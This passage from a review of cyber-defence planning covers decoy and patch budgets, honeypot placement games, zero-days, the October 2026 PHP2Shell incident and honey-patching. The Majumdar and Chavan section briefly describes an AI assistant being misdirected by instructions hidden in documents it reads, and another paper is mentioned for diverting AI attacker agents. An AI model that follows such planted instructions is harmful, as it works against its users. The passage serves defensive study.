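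#### A plan that relies on a perfect attacker

Since the defender chooses the attacker's probabilities in this single problem, it can also break ties in its own favour. In the invented case, *x* = 1 and *y* = 9 give the attacker a payoff of 9 from either option, and the solution can have the attacker always go to the decoy. A quantal-response attacker would go to the real server half the time.

Ma and colleagues measured a similar effect on an attack graph with 13 nodes, one real target and two possible decoy sites. The defender could distribute up to 3 units of decoy value. The plan for a rational attacker gave one decoy a value of 1.218 and left the other site unused. The plan for a quantal-response attacker gave both sites 1.313. The table shows the defender's score, which is the probability that the attacker ends up at a decoy. (The model can also count later arrivals for less.)

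| Plan designed for | Rational attacker | Quantal-response attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Rational attacker | 0.654 | 0.444 |
| Quantal-response attacker | 0.654 | 0.653 |

Planning for an imperfect attacker did not lower the defender's score here, while planning for a perfectly rational one could lower it substantially. The plan for a rational attacker fell from 0.433 to 0.321 on the 36-square grid when tested against a quantal-response attacker, but only from 0.476 to 0.469 on the 100-square grid. A defender can easily check for this weakness by testing a finished plan against a quantal-response attacker.

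Designing a plan for such an attacker takes much longer, because the attacker's problem is no longer linear. Ma and colleagues start with a pattern of attack and change it slightly in the defender's favour. They then look for the decoy values and extra costs that would bring a quantal-response attacker closest to this pattern, and repeat the two steps until the score stops improving. For the second step, they adapt inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for working out someone's goals from their behaviour. The method took nine minutes on the smaller grid and 35 on the larger one. It can also stop at a plan that small changes cannot improve, even though a very different plan would be better.

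#### Where the decoys go

Ma and colleagues used the 36-square grid to test both measures together, with the defender placing two decoys and penalizing certain moves. The attacker is a robot that tries to reach a target without entering a square with a sensor. It sometimes slips sideways. Without decoys, a quantal-response attacker reaches a real target 99% of the time.

| Decoy sites | Extra attack costs | Defender's score | Attacker reaches a real target |
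|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | No | 0.388 | 9.9% |
| First pair | Yes | 0.394 | 8.6% |
| Second pair | No | 0.699 | 4.0% |
| Second pair | Yes | 0.730 | 0.3% |

With the first pair of decoys, adding hardening raised the score by only 0.006, while moving the decoys raised it by 0.311. These figures suggest that a defender should place the decoys well before considering hardening.

Hardening does much better in the last column. With the second pair of decoys in place, it eliminated more than 90% of the attacks that still got through. The score barely reflects this because it counts only attackers who reach a decoy. An attacker who gives up or hits a sensor adds nothing to it, even though the hospital would be just as safe. A defender who cares about losses should therefore optimise the last column rather than the score.

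Neither column shows how much of one measure would substitute for a given amount of the other, because each measure has its own cap and Ma and colleagues did not test extra costs without decoys. The nine-minute method also requires the defender to choose the decoy sites in advance, a serious limitation when the sites matter this much. Trying every pair from 30 possible sites would take 435 runs, or about 65 hours on a problem the size of the smaller grid.

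### Real patches and real prices

*Optimal Deployments of Defense Mechanisms for the Internet of Things* (Ge, Cho and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to the hospital administrator's problem, because its defender buys actual patches and decoys from one budget. The case study is a hospital's medical imaging network with two servers, ten PCs and four imaging devices. The hospital can pay the manufacturers to patch the X-ray machine for $1,000, the ultrasound machine for $2,000, the CT scanner for $5,000 and the MRI machine for $6,000.

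Individual decoys are cheap by comparison. A fake imaging device costs $200, a fake PC $300 and a fake server $400, or $1,500 for a more convincing version that runs a full operating system. But the platform that manages the decoys costs $20,000. A hospital with a $25,000 budget that wants even one decoy therefore has $5,000 left for the decoys themselves and everything else.

Ge and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to search for plans that increase the share of decoys along routes to a fake server, increase the probability that an attacker follows such a route to the end, and save money. These goals conflict, so the algorithm returns a range of plans, each better than the others in some respect. The table compares three of the mixed plans with the simpler alternatives.

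| Plan | Patches | Decoys, excluding platform | Total cost | Routes to real servers | Routes to the fake server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | $0 | $0 | $0 | 108 | 0 |
| All four patches | $14,000 | $0 | $14,000 | 20 | 0 |
| All decoys | $0 | $2,900 | $22,900 | 108 | 68 |
| One patch, all decoys | $1,000 | $2,900 | $23,900 | 86 | 55 |
| Two patches, five simple decoys | $3,000 | $1,400 | $24,400 | 64 | 40 |
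| Two patches, three decoys with a convincing server | $3,000 | $1,900 | $24,900 | 64 | 34 |

Ge and colleagues conclude that combining the two measures is more effective than using either alone, but their figures do not settle the matter. Patching all four devices leaves far fewer routes to the real servers than any mixed plan and costs about $10,000 less. The algorithm could not have recommended patching alone, because both of its security goals measure only routes to decoys. The argument for spending more on a mixed plan is that decoys can expose an intruder already inside the network, which patches cannot do.

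The platform's price also affects the result. The most obvious combination, all four patches and a fake server, would cost at least $34,400, which exceeds the $25,000 budget. A hospital that already owned the platform would face a very different choice.

#### What a strategic attacker would do

Ge and colleagues average over all the attacker's routes rather than assuming the attacker picks the best one. They leave a game-theoretic version to future work, but their figures show roughly how a strategic attacker would change the answer.

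Each patch removes exactly 22 routes. The 20 routes that remain after all four patches match the number of ways to pair the ten PCs with the two servers, which suggests that an attacker can go straight from any PC to either server. The model also assumes that exploits on real machines always work. An attacker who picks the best route can therefore start from a PC and ignore the imaging devices, so $14,000 of patches would not reduce the attacker's chance of success. Patches for the PCs and servers would stop the attacker, but they are not among the options.

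A fake server still helps because every route ends at a server. Suppose the attacker picks at random among two real servers and a convincing fake. Ge and colleagues assume that such a fake fools an attacker 90% of the time, so it would stop 30% of attacks. The fake and its platform cost $21,500, which is worth paying only if the hospital would otherwise expect to lose more than about $72,000 to such attacks over the period the price covers.

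A defender who counted routes would prefer patches, but this calculation favours a honeypot for the same network and prices. Counting routes is a poor substitute for working out the attacker's best response, because an attacker needs only one good route.

#### How reliable the search is

The case study has only 3,072 possible plans, so a computer could list them all. Ge and colleagues also simulated networks with up to 200 internet-connected devices, which they patched in groups of 25. These networks had up to about a million possible plans. The genetic algorithm's running time grew far more slowly than an exhaustive search's.

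However, the algorithm began to miss good plans as the networks grew. On the smaller networks, it found all the plans that scored best on a single goal, but on the largest it found only half. Letting it consider more plans for longer fixed this but raised the running time from 22 minutes to 67. On a network too large for an exhaustive check, a defender could rerun the search with more plans and see whether the answer changes.

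### One budget and a strategic attacker

The games by Chakraborty, Milani and Ma and their colleagues have an attacker who responds to the defence, but none of them includes a patch that removes a flaw. Ge and colleagues have real patches and a single budget but no such attacker. A modeller could combine these features by making four changes to the one-level program that Ma and colleagues use for a rational attacker:

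- Turn each extra cost into a yes-or-no patch. If the defender buys the patch, the step costs more than the attacker could ever gain, so a rational attacker never takes it.
- Replace the two caps with one budget that covers the price of every patch and honeypot.
- Minimise the expected loss at real targets instead of maximising visits to decoys.
- Let honeypots change the odds for an attacker who is choosing among similar machines.

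The last change is the hardest because the attacker's chance of touching a honeypot depends on how many there are, and multiplying that chance by the attacker's choices makes the program nonlinear. One solution is to create a separate version of each attack step for zero, one, two or three honeypots, each with the matching probability built in. The defender then makes exactly one version available and pays for the honeypots it requires. This keeps the program linear but adds many more yes-or-no choices, so it suits a network with dozens of attack steps better than one with thousands.

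For larger networks, a defender could start with a plan that uses the whole budget and keep exchanging one measure for another as long as each exchange reduces the loss. This avoids one weakness of the greedy method, which cannot undo a purchase. In the twelve-host network, swapping one honeypot for one cheap patch, or the reverse, eventually reaches the best plan at every budget from 10 to 15 units.

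A search that exchanges only one measure at a time would fail in the example by Milani and colleagues, where two fake connections are useless separately but valuable together. The search should therefore also try some exchanges of two or three measures at once, and should start from several different plans, including one with only patches and one with only honeypots. It may still miss the best plan. Running the same search on a part of the network small enough to solve exactly gives some idea of how far its plan falls short of the best one.

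### Language models in place of a solver

All these methods take time, and a defender must rerun them whenever the network changes. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can learn to produce the new plan directly. Its game includes only honeypots, which the defender places on the connections of an attack graph. Machines keep leaving the network, as they might in a mobile military unit, and each departure requires a new randomised plan.

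The computation needed for an exact solution grows quickly with the size of the network. If *m* connections lie on attack routes and the defender has *H* honeypots, the number of possible placements grows roughly as *m* to the power *H*. With three honeypots, doubling the number of connections multiplies the placements by eight. Because computation grows faster than the square of the problem's size, it can increase more than sixtyfold.

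Sayed and colleagues used an exact solver to create 3,015 examples on networks of 8 to 25 nodes, all with a single honeypot. They fine-tuned six open models by training them further on the correct answers to about a third of these, then tested them on 1,524 other examples. The table shows how much more the defender loses to a best-responding attacker than with the ideal plan.

| Method | Extra loss | Time per plan |
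|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 9.09 | 0.1 seconds |
| Best fine-tuned model (Mistral-7B) | 216.80 | 2.8 seconds |
| Every placement equally likely | 479.94 | Almost none |
| Best model without fine-tuning (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) | 511.16 | 1.3 seconds |
| Honeypots on the most central connections | 636.30 | Almost none |

The solver's small extra loss comes from its numerical tolerance. The defender's total loss averaged 373 with the solver, 581 with the best fine-tuned model and 844 with the uniform plan. Fine-tuning helped, since without it no model did better than the uniform plan. The commercial models in the test were small, cheap versions and had to answer directly. A model that can run code could call the solver instead.

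Placing honeypots on the most central connections, as an administrator might well do by instinct, did much worse than the uniform plan because an attacker can predict those placements and go around them.

The average hides the fact that the best fine-tuned model did well mainly when the change hardly mattered. Its extra loss was 91 when the machine that left was not on any attack route, but 433 when it was, barely better than the uniform plan's 451. Even that success may partly reflect memorization, because Sayed and colleagues split the examples at random, so the same network could appear in both training and testing with a different machine missing.

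The harder cases are the ones that resemble patching, because removing a machine from the attack graph has the same effect as repairing it so that no attack can pass through. A defender who wants to move honeypots after each round of patches would need the model to perform well in these cases.

The best model also gave a valid set of probabilities only 72% of the time. In the other cases, the probabilities did not add up to one or did not match the list of placements.

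Sayed and colleagues expect language models to become faster than the solver on larger networks with more honeypots, because a description of a network grows much more slowly than the number of possible plans. In the experiments, however, the models received a full list of placements and attack routes, along with precomputed payoffs. The expected advantage depends on leaving those lists out, which would make the task harder for the model. On networks of up to 25 nodes with one honeypot, the solver is more accurate and 28 times faster than the models.

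## Unknown vulnerabilities, late patches and repeated moves

The allocation methods described so far assume a fixed list of vulnerabilities, patches that work as soon as the defender pays for them, and a defender who moves only once. On a real network, attackers exploit flaws that nobody has listed, patches arrive late, and the defender has to allocate a budget repeatedly.

### A route that only the attacker can see

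In the twelve-host network, a zero-day changed how many honeypots the defender needed. On an attack graph, it also changes where they should go, because it can open a route missing from the defender's map. *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* studies this with a game in which the attacker picks a complete route from an entry point to a target, and the defender places a limited number of honeypots on the connections between hosts. For each host on the route, the defender gains if a honeypot is in the way and loses if not, in both cases in proportion to the host's value. Each honeypot reduces the defender's payoff, and each step reduces the attacker's.

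The game is zero-sum, so its Nash and Stackelberg solutions coincide and a linear program can find them:

The defender chooses a probability for each honeypot placement to maximise *W*, subject to the defender's expected payoff being at least *W* against every attack route.

The program needs a full list of honeypot placements. Even the test network, with only 20 hosts and 22 connections, has 1,794 ways to place up to three honeypots. The paper does not prove that the problem is hard, however.

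This game represents a zero-day as one extra connection that the defender doesn't know about. The defender keeps the strategy that was best without it, and the attacker chooses a new route. The researchers tested each plausible missing connection this way. The attacker's expected reward rose from 153 with no zero-day to 401 with the worst one and 307 with the tenth-worst. Some connections made no difference. The most damaging ones either were shortcuts close to a target or opened several new routes at once.

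A defender can therefore work out where a zero-day would hurt most without knowing whether one exists. The paper tests several ways to use this. One puts an extra honeypot on the most dangerous missing connection, and another also weighs how likely each connection is to exist. A third adds no honeypots but raises the value of the hosts next to the dangerous connections and solves the game again, which moves the existing honeypots closer to those hosts. All three caught more attackers than doing nothing, whereas an extra honeypot in a random place hardly helped. Moving existing honeypots helped less as their number grew, and made little difference beyond three.

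Honeypots caught attackers more often at well-connected hosts some distance from the targets. This conflicts with Park and Dagher's model, which places honeypots close to the targets. A honeypot beside a target is useless if the zero-day gives the attacker another way in.

The game has no patches, but the same test would work for them, and it would show that patches can sometimes help against a zero-day. In the television company's database network, suppose an intruder uses a zero-day to get past the web server. The known database exploit works 40% of the time and guessing the password works 10% of the time, so an intruder who tries both succeeds 46% of the time. Patching the database lowers that to 10%. The twelve-host network offered no such protection because the attacker could reach every host in a single step.

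### Honeypots that use up an attacker's exploits

A zero-day loses much of its value once defenders have seen it. *Optimally Blending Honeypots into Production Networks* (Zaman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) models this effect. An organisation has real computers at fixed network addresses, plus some spare addresses. At each spare address, the defender can pay to install a honeypot or leave the address empty. The attacker has *n* new exploits, each of which works on every real machine.

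The attacker goes down a list of machines, starting with the most attractive, and skips each one with a probability that reflects how much it looks like a honeypot. Breaking into a real machine costs the attacker nothing, and the exploit remains usable. Attacking a honeypot reveals one exploit, which the organisation's ordinary defences can then block. The attacker stops after losing all *n* exploits or reaching the end of the list. The defender wants to minimise:

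> Expected loss = Σ *v*ⱼ × (1 − *q*ⱼ) × P(the attacker has hit fewer than *n* honeypots before reaching *j*)

The sum covers every real machine *j*. Its value is *v*ⱼ, and *q*ⱼ is the probability that the attacker skips it.

Suppose an attacker has one new exploit and a list of machines that includes four real servers, each worth 100. The attacker tries each machine on the list with probability 0.8. With no honeypots, the expected loss is 320. A honeypot at the top of the list reduces the loss to 64, one after the second server reduces it to 192, and one at the end leaves it at 320. A honeypot therefore needs to look attractive enough for the attacker to try it early.

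If the attacker has two exploits, a single honeypot does not reduce the loss, wherever it is placed, because the attacker can finish the list with the other exploit. Two honeypots at the top reduce the loss to 115. In this model, honeypots help only if the defender has at least as many of them as the attacker has exploits. A greedy algorithm could fail here for the same reason as in Milani and colleagues' example, where one fake connection was useless without the other.

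Zaman and colleagues prove that deciding whether a budget can keep the loss below a given level is NP-complete. Their proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list multiply to a given value. Products arise here because the chance of getting past several honeypots is the product of the chances of getting past each one.

Their exact algorithm works down the attacker's list and considers both options at every spare address, so the number of partial plans can double each time. For each partial plan, it records the money spent, the expected loss so far and the probability that the attacker has lost zero, one, two or more exploits. A faster version groups plans with nearly equal figures and keeps only the cheapest in each group. It can come as close to the smallest possible loss as the defender likes, but its running time grows steeply with the number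 of exploits. For 270 addresses and five exploits, this guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest, because the worst-case formula gives more than 10¹⁹ steps, while a network with 15 spare addresses has only 32,768 possible placements to check.

The simulations used 255 real computers, 15 to 30 spare addresses and attackers with 5, 10 or 15 new exploits. Honeypots worked very well as long as the attacker was poor at telling them from real machines. The defender's loss rose slowly as the attacker's reconnaissance improved, then sharply once the reconnaissance passed a threshold. Losses were more predictable against attackers who liked risk, because cautious attackers reordered their target lists after small changes in how suspicious a machine looked.

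The largest budgets in these simulations could buy a honeypot for nearly every spare address, but the smallest would typically buy about a dozen at most. According to the formula, a dozen honeypots do nothing against an attacker with 15 exploits. This holds only if every exploit works on every machine. If some worked only on Windows and others only on Linux, making the attacker lose even one exploit could protect part of the network.

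The model is an optimisation problem, not a full Stackelberg game, because the attacker's order is an input. An attacker who learned the placement rule could choose a different order. The model also omits patches and assumes that one contact with a honeypot immediately makes an exploit useless throughout the network. In practice, someone has to notice the contact, understand the exploit and block it everywhere.

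Honeypots can catch zero-days. Amazon runs a worldwide network of them called MadPot, and AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* reports that MadPot detected attempts to exploit a Citrix flaw before its public disclosure. CyberScoop reported that the same attacker was exploiting a flaw in Cisco's identity software before Cisco had disclosed and patched it. A company with sensors all over the internet is much more likely to catch a zero-day than a hospital with three honeypots, although the hospital can benefit from the company's warning.

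### A race to find the flaw

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, make time part of the game. Their model is meant for systems such as an AI assistant that reads documents, which an attacker can misdirect by hiding instructions in a document. The model has no honeypots or network, but its mathematics also applies to ordinary software.

They first consider a fixed list of flaws, each with at least a 5% chance of being found in every round of testing, and assume that every repair works and lasts. For a list of 300 flaws, their bound gives at least a 99% chance that the defender has repaired them all within 207 rounds. If the list keeps growing, as the hospital's does by 40 flaws a week, the defender still repairs each flaw eventually, but there may always be at least one open.

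The Stackelberg game then concerns a single flaw. The defender moves first and buys a discovery rate *d*, at which it finds and removes the flaw before a break-in, and a repair rate *f*, at which it ends a break-in that has already happened. The attacker sees both rates and chooses how hard to search for the flaw, which determines its own discovery rate *a*.

All these rates are constant, so in a very short time *t* the attacker finds the flaw with probability *at* and the defender with probability *dt*. Whoever finds it first wins the race, and the attacker's chance of winning is its share of the combined rate, *a*/(*a* + *d*). A break-in then lasts 1/*f* on average. If the attacker gains *v* per unit of time inside and pays *c* per unit of search, its expected payoff is:

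> *U* = (*v*/*f*) × *a*/(*a* + *d*) − *ca*

The attacker searches harder until a little more effort costs as much as it gains. Setting the derivative of *U* to zero gives:

> (*a* + *d*)² = *vd*/(*cf*)
>
> Chance of a break-in = 1 − √(*cdf*/*v*)

When *d* × *f* reaches *v*/*c*, this chance falls to zero and the attacker does not search. The defender can reach that threshold by finding flaws faster, ending break-ins faster, or both.

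Deterrence may cost more than it saves. The defender minimises its spending plus its expected loss, and the best plan depends on the price of raising each rate by one unit. In the main numerical example, both rates start at 1, *v* is 4, *c* is 1 and the defender loses 8 per unit of time while compromised. The table applies the model's formulas to five pairs of prices. The last column averages over all cases, including those with no break-in.

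| Price of discovery | Price of repair | What the defender funds | Chance of a break-in | Average time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | Neither | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 6 | Discovery only | 33% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | Repair only | 36% | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 2 | Both, but attacks continue | 33% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2 | Both, enough to deter | 0% | 0 |

Repair is cheaper in the fourth row than in the second, which makes break-ins shorter but no rarer. Majumdar and Chavan show the same effect more clearly when they reduce the attacker's search cost to 0.25 and set the prices at 0.6 for discovery and 1.2 for repair. A defender who can buy only discovery raises *d* to 2.78 and leaves *f* at 1, while one who can buy both chooses a *d* of 1.21 and an *f* of 2.30. The product of *d* and *f* is the same, so the chance of a break-in is 58% either way, but the average time compromised falls from 0.58 to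 0.25 when the defender can buy both. A security team that counted only break-ins would miss this benefit of spending on repair.

When attacks are cheaper still, with a search cost of 0.125, the defender does best to spend only on repair, which reduces its total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. This is relevant if AI makes exploits cheaper to develop, although Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration and did not fit them to real attacks.

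A count of attack attempts can also mislead. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, by Ebel and Mitra, uses an earlier leader–follower model and finds that attackers at first make more attempts as the defence improves. In its example, when each attempt has a 75% chance of success, the attacker does best by making about 1.9 attempts. When better security cuts that chance to 24%, the attacker makes about 3.7 attempts, yet the overall chance of a breach falls from 93% to 63%. The attacker gives up only when the chance per attempt drops below about 10%. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach this point the "Price of Deterrence".

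A modeller could add honeypots to the race as a purchase that raises both rates. A honeypot can reveal an exploit before the attacker uses it on a real machine, which raises *d*, and it can reveal an intruder already inside, which raises *f*. Deterrence depends on the product of the two rates, so a honeypot that raised each by 20% would raise the product by 44%. There are no published figures for the size of these effects.

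The race also gives a simple way to value faster patching of a known vulnerability. If a patch takes an average of 30 days to install and an attacker would arrive after an average of 60, the attacker arrives first a third of the time. Halving the installation time reduces this to 20%. If the attacker would arrive after an average of only 5 days, the same improvement reduces the risk only from 86% to 75%. A defender who cannot patch within days gains little from patching somewhat faster, and a honeypot that limits the damage becomes relatively more valuable.

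### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, led to what *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes as mass patching worldwide. The flaws allowed an attacker to run code on a web server without logging in.

News of the flaws leaked before the patches were ready, and honeypots recorded much of what followed. CJ Moses, who heads security at Amazon, wrote that MadPot had captured an exploit attempt four days before disclosure. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) give timelines from the two security companies' own sensors.

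| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 October | PHP's maintainers reserve identifiers for the two flaws |
| 17 October | MadPot records an exploitation attempt |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's honeypots receive their first request that resembles an exploit |
| 21 October, 08:36 | GreyNoise sees its first related scan |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled release of the patches |
| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to its KEV catalogue |
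| 28 October, 05:14 | An attacker first breaks into one of GreyNoise's deliberately vulnerable sensors |

For at least four days there was no patch to install, so no patching budget could have protected anyone. If attackers reach a given organisation once every 60 days on average, it has about a 6% chance of being attacked in a four-day gap, however quickly it installs patches afterwards. By the last day, defenders had heard of the flaws, so they were no longer zero-days in the usual sense, but there was still no patch. Some administrators took their websites offline. Others used stopgaps such as blocking certain file uploads, although *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a PHP developer who insisted that "the only mitigation is patching". A budget model needs to include such temporary measures, which reduce service instead of using administrators' time.

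The honeypots gave less warning than the dates suggest. Poireault's (2026) *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* and other reports of Amazon's discovery appeared on 22 October, after the patches were out. The exploit therefore remained usable for days after it was used on a honeypot, contrary to the assumption by Zaman and colleagues that a single such use makes an exploit useless.

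The evidence a honeypot could collect also depended on its quality. OffSeq used low-interaction decoys, which recorded attempts but had no real PHP server for an attacker to break into. GreyNoise's vulnerable sensors could confirm a break-in and record the commands the attacker ran. By 28 October, GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts and two successes, both from the same address. The ratio of successes to attempts can't be used as a success rate in an attack graph, because only a vulnerable sensor can record a success.

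This distinction helps to reconcile the news reports. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, described mass activity soon after the release, while SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found few signs of large-scale success. Attackers were evidently trying the flaws widely but rarely getting in, so many organisations that patched within a few days were probably in time. Arghire adds that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. Their defenders may have to upgrade the software or find a special fix, which costs much more than a routine patch.

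Within days, PHP's maintainers had a third flaw to deal with. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*, the flaw requires an unlikely combination of settings, and its repair would wait for a routine release. Defenders who had just finished an emergency round of patches therefore had another known vulnerability with no patch available.

In another recent case, AWS reported that groups linked to China attacked a flaw called React2Shell within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. AWS separately claims, in a post about one of its security products, that attackers find exposed systems within 90 seconds and start trying to exploit them within three minutes, but it measures those times from when a system goes online, not from when a flaw becomes public. These cases show how short the delay from disclosure to exploitation can be, but they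 do not establish a typical delay because widely reported emergencies are not a fair sample.

Majumdar and Chavan use a constant attack rate, but attacks on a flaw may be rare for years and then surge on the day it leaks. A defender could represent this with a low rate before disclosure and a much higher one afterwards, which would make the first days of patching worth far more than the later ones.

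### When the defender can move again

Laszka, Koutsoukos and Vorobeychik object to the one-time commitment in Stackelberg games in *Towards High-Resolution Multi-Stage Security Games* (2019). A Stackelberg game ends when the attacker responds. In practice, the defender can then patch the flaw the attacker used and rebuild the damaged machines, and the attacker can switch to another flaw. They conclude that Stackelberg security games suit proactive defence, which the defender sets up before an attack, but not reactive defence, such as disconnecting or reinstalling a machine that seems compromised.

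Limiting the game to one round affects honeypots more than patches. A patch installed in advance works without further action, but much of a honeypot's value comes from what the defender does after the alarm. A one-round game leaves out that response, so the modeller has to replace it with a fixed reward for catching the attacker. If the hospital's staff take three days to respond to an alert, a reward that assumes an immediate response will overstate the value of honeypots.

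Laszka and colleagues propose stochastic games, in which the defender and attacker alternate moves and each move changes the state of the network. A Stackelberg game is the special case with one round. Stochastic games are hard to solve because a network can have so many states. Twelve hosts that can each be unpatched, patched or compromised give 531,441 possible states, and 300 flaws that can each be open or repaired give about 10⁹⁰. The defender also doesn't know the true state, because some break-ins go unnoticed. Laszka and colleagues suggest simplifying the problem with more detailed models of particular networks, and looking for good strategies with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

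A simpler approach is to keep the one-round game and solve it again whenever the network changes. Each week, the hospital would remove repaired flaws from the model, add new ones, update its estimates of the attackers and allocate the next 80 hours. Sayed and colleagues already do this in their game for mobile networks, making a new honeypot plan each time a machine leaves. Zaman and colleagues also expect honeypots to work better if the defender moves them from time to time.

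Solving the game again each round is a good approximation only if each solution accounts for the later rounds. Suppose the hospital has two spare hours a week for ten weeks. Each week, it can use them either to install a patch, which reduces the expected loss by 1 in that week and every later week, or to run a honeypot, which reduces the loss by 1.5 in that week only. A planner who considers only the current week always chooses the honeypot and saves 15 in total. The best plan is to patch for nine weeks and run the honeypot in the tenth, which saves 55.5. Solving the weekly game can produce this plan if the value of each patch includes its benefits over all the remaining weeks.

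Unspent resources also have value when there are future rounds, unlike in a one-time game with a fixed budget. Suppose ten hours of routine patching would prevent an expected loss of 8. If there is a 10% chance of an emergency like PHP's, in which the same ten hours would prevent a loss of 100, holding them in reserve would prevent an expected loss of 10. The team could hold the hours back early in the week and use them for routine patches on Friday if no emergency had occurred.

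A defender who repeatedly re-solves the game can also lose the advantage of moving first. Suppose an intruder is considering an attack on a server that a hospital needs. If the hospital shuts the server down in response, it loses 6 and the intruder loses 1. If it leaves the server running, it loses 4 and the intruder gains 3. A hospital that waits until it is attacked to decide will leave the server running, and an intruder who expects this will attack. If the hospital had installed an automatic shutdown that the intruder knew about, the intruder would not attack and the hospital would lose nothing.

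Laszka and colleagues describe a version of the stochastic game that captures such commitments. The defender announces a policy for every situation, and the attacker then chooses its own policy. This version is much harder to solve than the ordinary stochastic game, partly because the best response to an intrusion may depend on earlier events as well as the current state of the network. A hospital could still combine the two approaches by replanning its patches and honeypots each week while keeping a few fixed rules for responding to honeypot alerts.

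## Patches that redirect the attacker to a honeypot

A defender can combine a patch and a honeypot on one host, although the budget models described so far treat them as separate purchases. A honey-patch closes a known vulnerability as an ordinary patch does, but when someone tries to exploit the flaw, the patched program silently moves the attacker into a honeypot instead of returning an error. Frederico Araujo and colleagues introduced the technique in 2014.

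Ordinary patches help attackers choose targets. In *Experiences with Honey-Patching in Active Cyber Security Education*, Araujo, Shapouri and colleagues point out that a test request may return garbage from an unpatched server but an error message from a patched one. An attacker can therefore scan a large network quickly and concentrate on the unpatched machines. A honey-patched server responds as if it were still vulnerable.

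### From error message to false success

Many security patches consist of a test for dangerous input and code that rejects it. A honey-patch keeps the test but redirects the attacker to a honeypot instead of rejecting the input. *Deception-Enhanced Threat Sensing for Resilient Intrusion Detection* gives a minimal example with a program that reads item *i* from a list without checking that the list is long enough.

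| Version | What happens when an attacker asks for an item past the end of the list |
|---|---|
| Unpatched | The program reads memory that the attacker should not see |
| Patched | The program stops |
| Honey-patched | The program copies the session into a decoy and reads the decoy's memory |

Araujo, Shapouri and colleagues honey-patched Shellshock, a 2014 flaw in the command program Bash that let attackers run commands on millions of web servers. An attack on their server goes as follows:

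1. The attacker hides a command in a web request.
2. The test from the official patch recognises it.
3. The server copies the attacker's session into an isolated container with false data and ends the original session. Other users notice nothing.
4. Inside the container, the program skips the rejection, so the command runs as it would on an unpatched server.
5. The attacker explores the container while monitoring software logs selected file activity and network traffic.

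The container starts as a clone of a live program, so the defender also has to remove real secrets, such as other users' passwords, from the container's memory.

In April 2015, seven computer science students at the University of Texas at Dallas attacked this server without knowing about the honey-patch. All seven thought they had broken in, and none noticed anything suspicious in about 30 minutes. They had little or no security experience, so this is weak evidence about professional attackers.

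In the five-action attack graph described earlier, an ordinary patch for the database exploit lowers the chance of losing the database from 24.8% to 9.2%. Some risk remains because the attacker can still guess the password. With a honey-patch, an unsuspecting attacker whose exploit would have worked lands in a fake database and has no reason to start guessing. The chance of loss falls to 5.1%, almost as low as the 4.6% from an ordinary patch and a separate fake database together. An attacker who knows about the honey-patch goes straight to guessing, and the chance is 9.2%, the same as with an ordinary patch.

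### Which flaws qualify, and what can go wrong

A honey-patch is built on an existing patch, so nobody could have honey-patched PHP during the four days in October 2026 when attackers were exploiting it and no patch existed. Once a patch is out, adapting it can be quick. Araujo, Shapouri and colleagues had a honey-patch for Shellshock within hours of the flaw's disclosure. But the patch must contain a test that separates attacks from normal use, and a patch that removes a feature or redesigns a component may not include one. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) divert AI attackers without a patch for the specific flaw.

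Installing a honey-patch need not interrupt the service for long. *Trapped in Transparency* (Chauhan, 2022) describes a tool called Insider that loads the new code into a running program's memory, pauses the program briefly, and redirects the vulnerable function to its replacement. Performance afterward is a bigger concern. According to Chauhan, honey-patches use more computing resources and slow the program down, which can alert the attacker.

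Chauhan notes that carefully crafted exploits can also detect a honey-patch, and Zhu and colleagues report that some honey-patches fail formal security tests, including tests of whether an attacker can tell a real patch from a fake one. Even if the deception fails, the flaw is still closed, which is an important advantage over a separate honeypot.

Honey-patches introduce new risks. Once the students in Dallas learned about the trap, one proposed attacking the proxy that connects visitors to the real server and the copies. A flaw in the proxy could let an intruder escape the honeypot. Honest users could also be caught. If a malformed but innocent request triggers the test, an ordinary patch returns an error, while a honey-patch might leave a nurse entering patient data into a fake system.

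### Choosing which flaws to imitate

A server that always pretends to have the same flaws becomes predictable. In *Software Deception Steering through Version Emulation*, Araujo, Sengupta and colleagues therefore have the defender periodically rebuild its software to imitate a different vulnerable version. They model this as a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the defender is unsure what type of attacker it faces.

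The defender chooses which of twelve flaws to honey-patch and applies ordinary patches to the others where it can. Some patches change the same line of code and cannot be used together, which leaves 17 possible combinations. The attacker is one of three types. A "script kiddie" uses only public exploits, an "early adopter" uses only recent public exploits, and an expert can exploit all twelve flaws. The attacker knows how often the defender uses each combination but not which one is currently in use.

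The payoffs come mainly from CVSS scores:

| State of the flaw the attacker tries | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Honey-patched | Gains information about the attacker | Loses the cost of the exploit |
| Patched | Loses a fraction of the impact score | Pays for the exploit but learns that the flaw is closed |
| Open | Loses the full impact score | Gains the overall score |

The defender's reward for trapping an attacker is lowest for attacks that only disrupt a service and highest for attempts to take over the system. The defender also uses alerts to update its beliefs about which of three types the attacker is. For example, if it starts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the second being for an early adopter, and then sees an exploit too old for an early adopter, the probabilities become 0.67, 0 and 0.33.

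Araujo and colleagues solved the game with a mixed-integer program and averaged the results over twelve runs, each with a different exploit detected.

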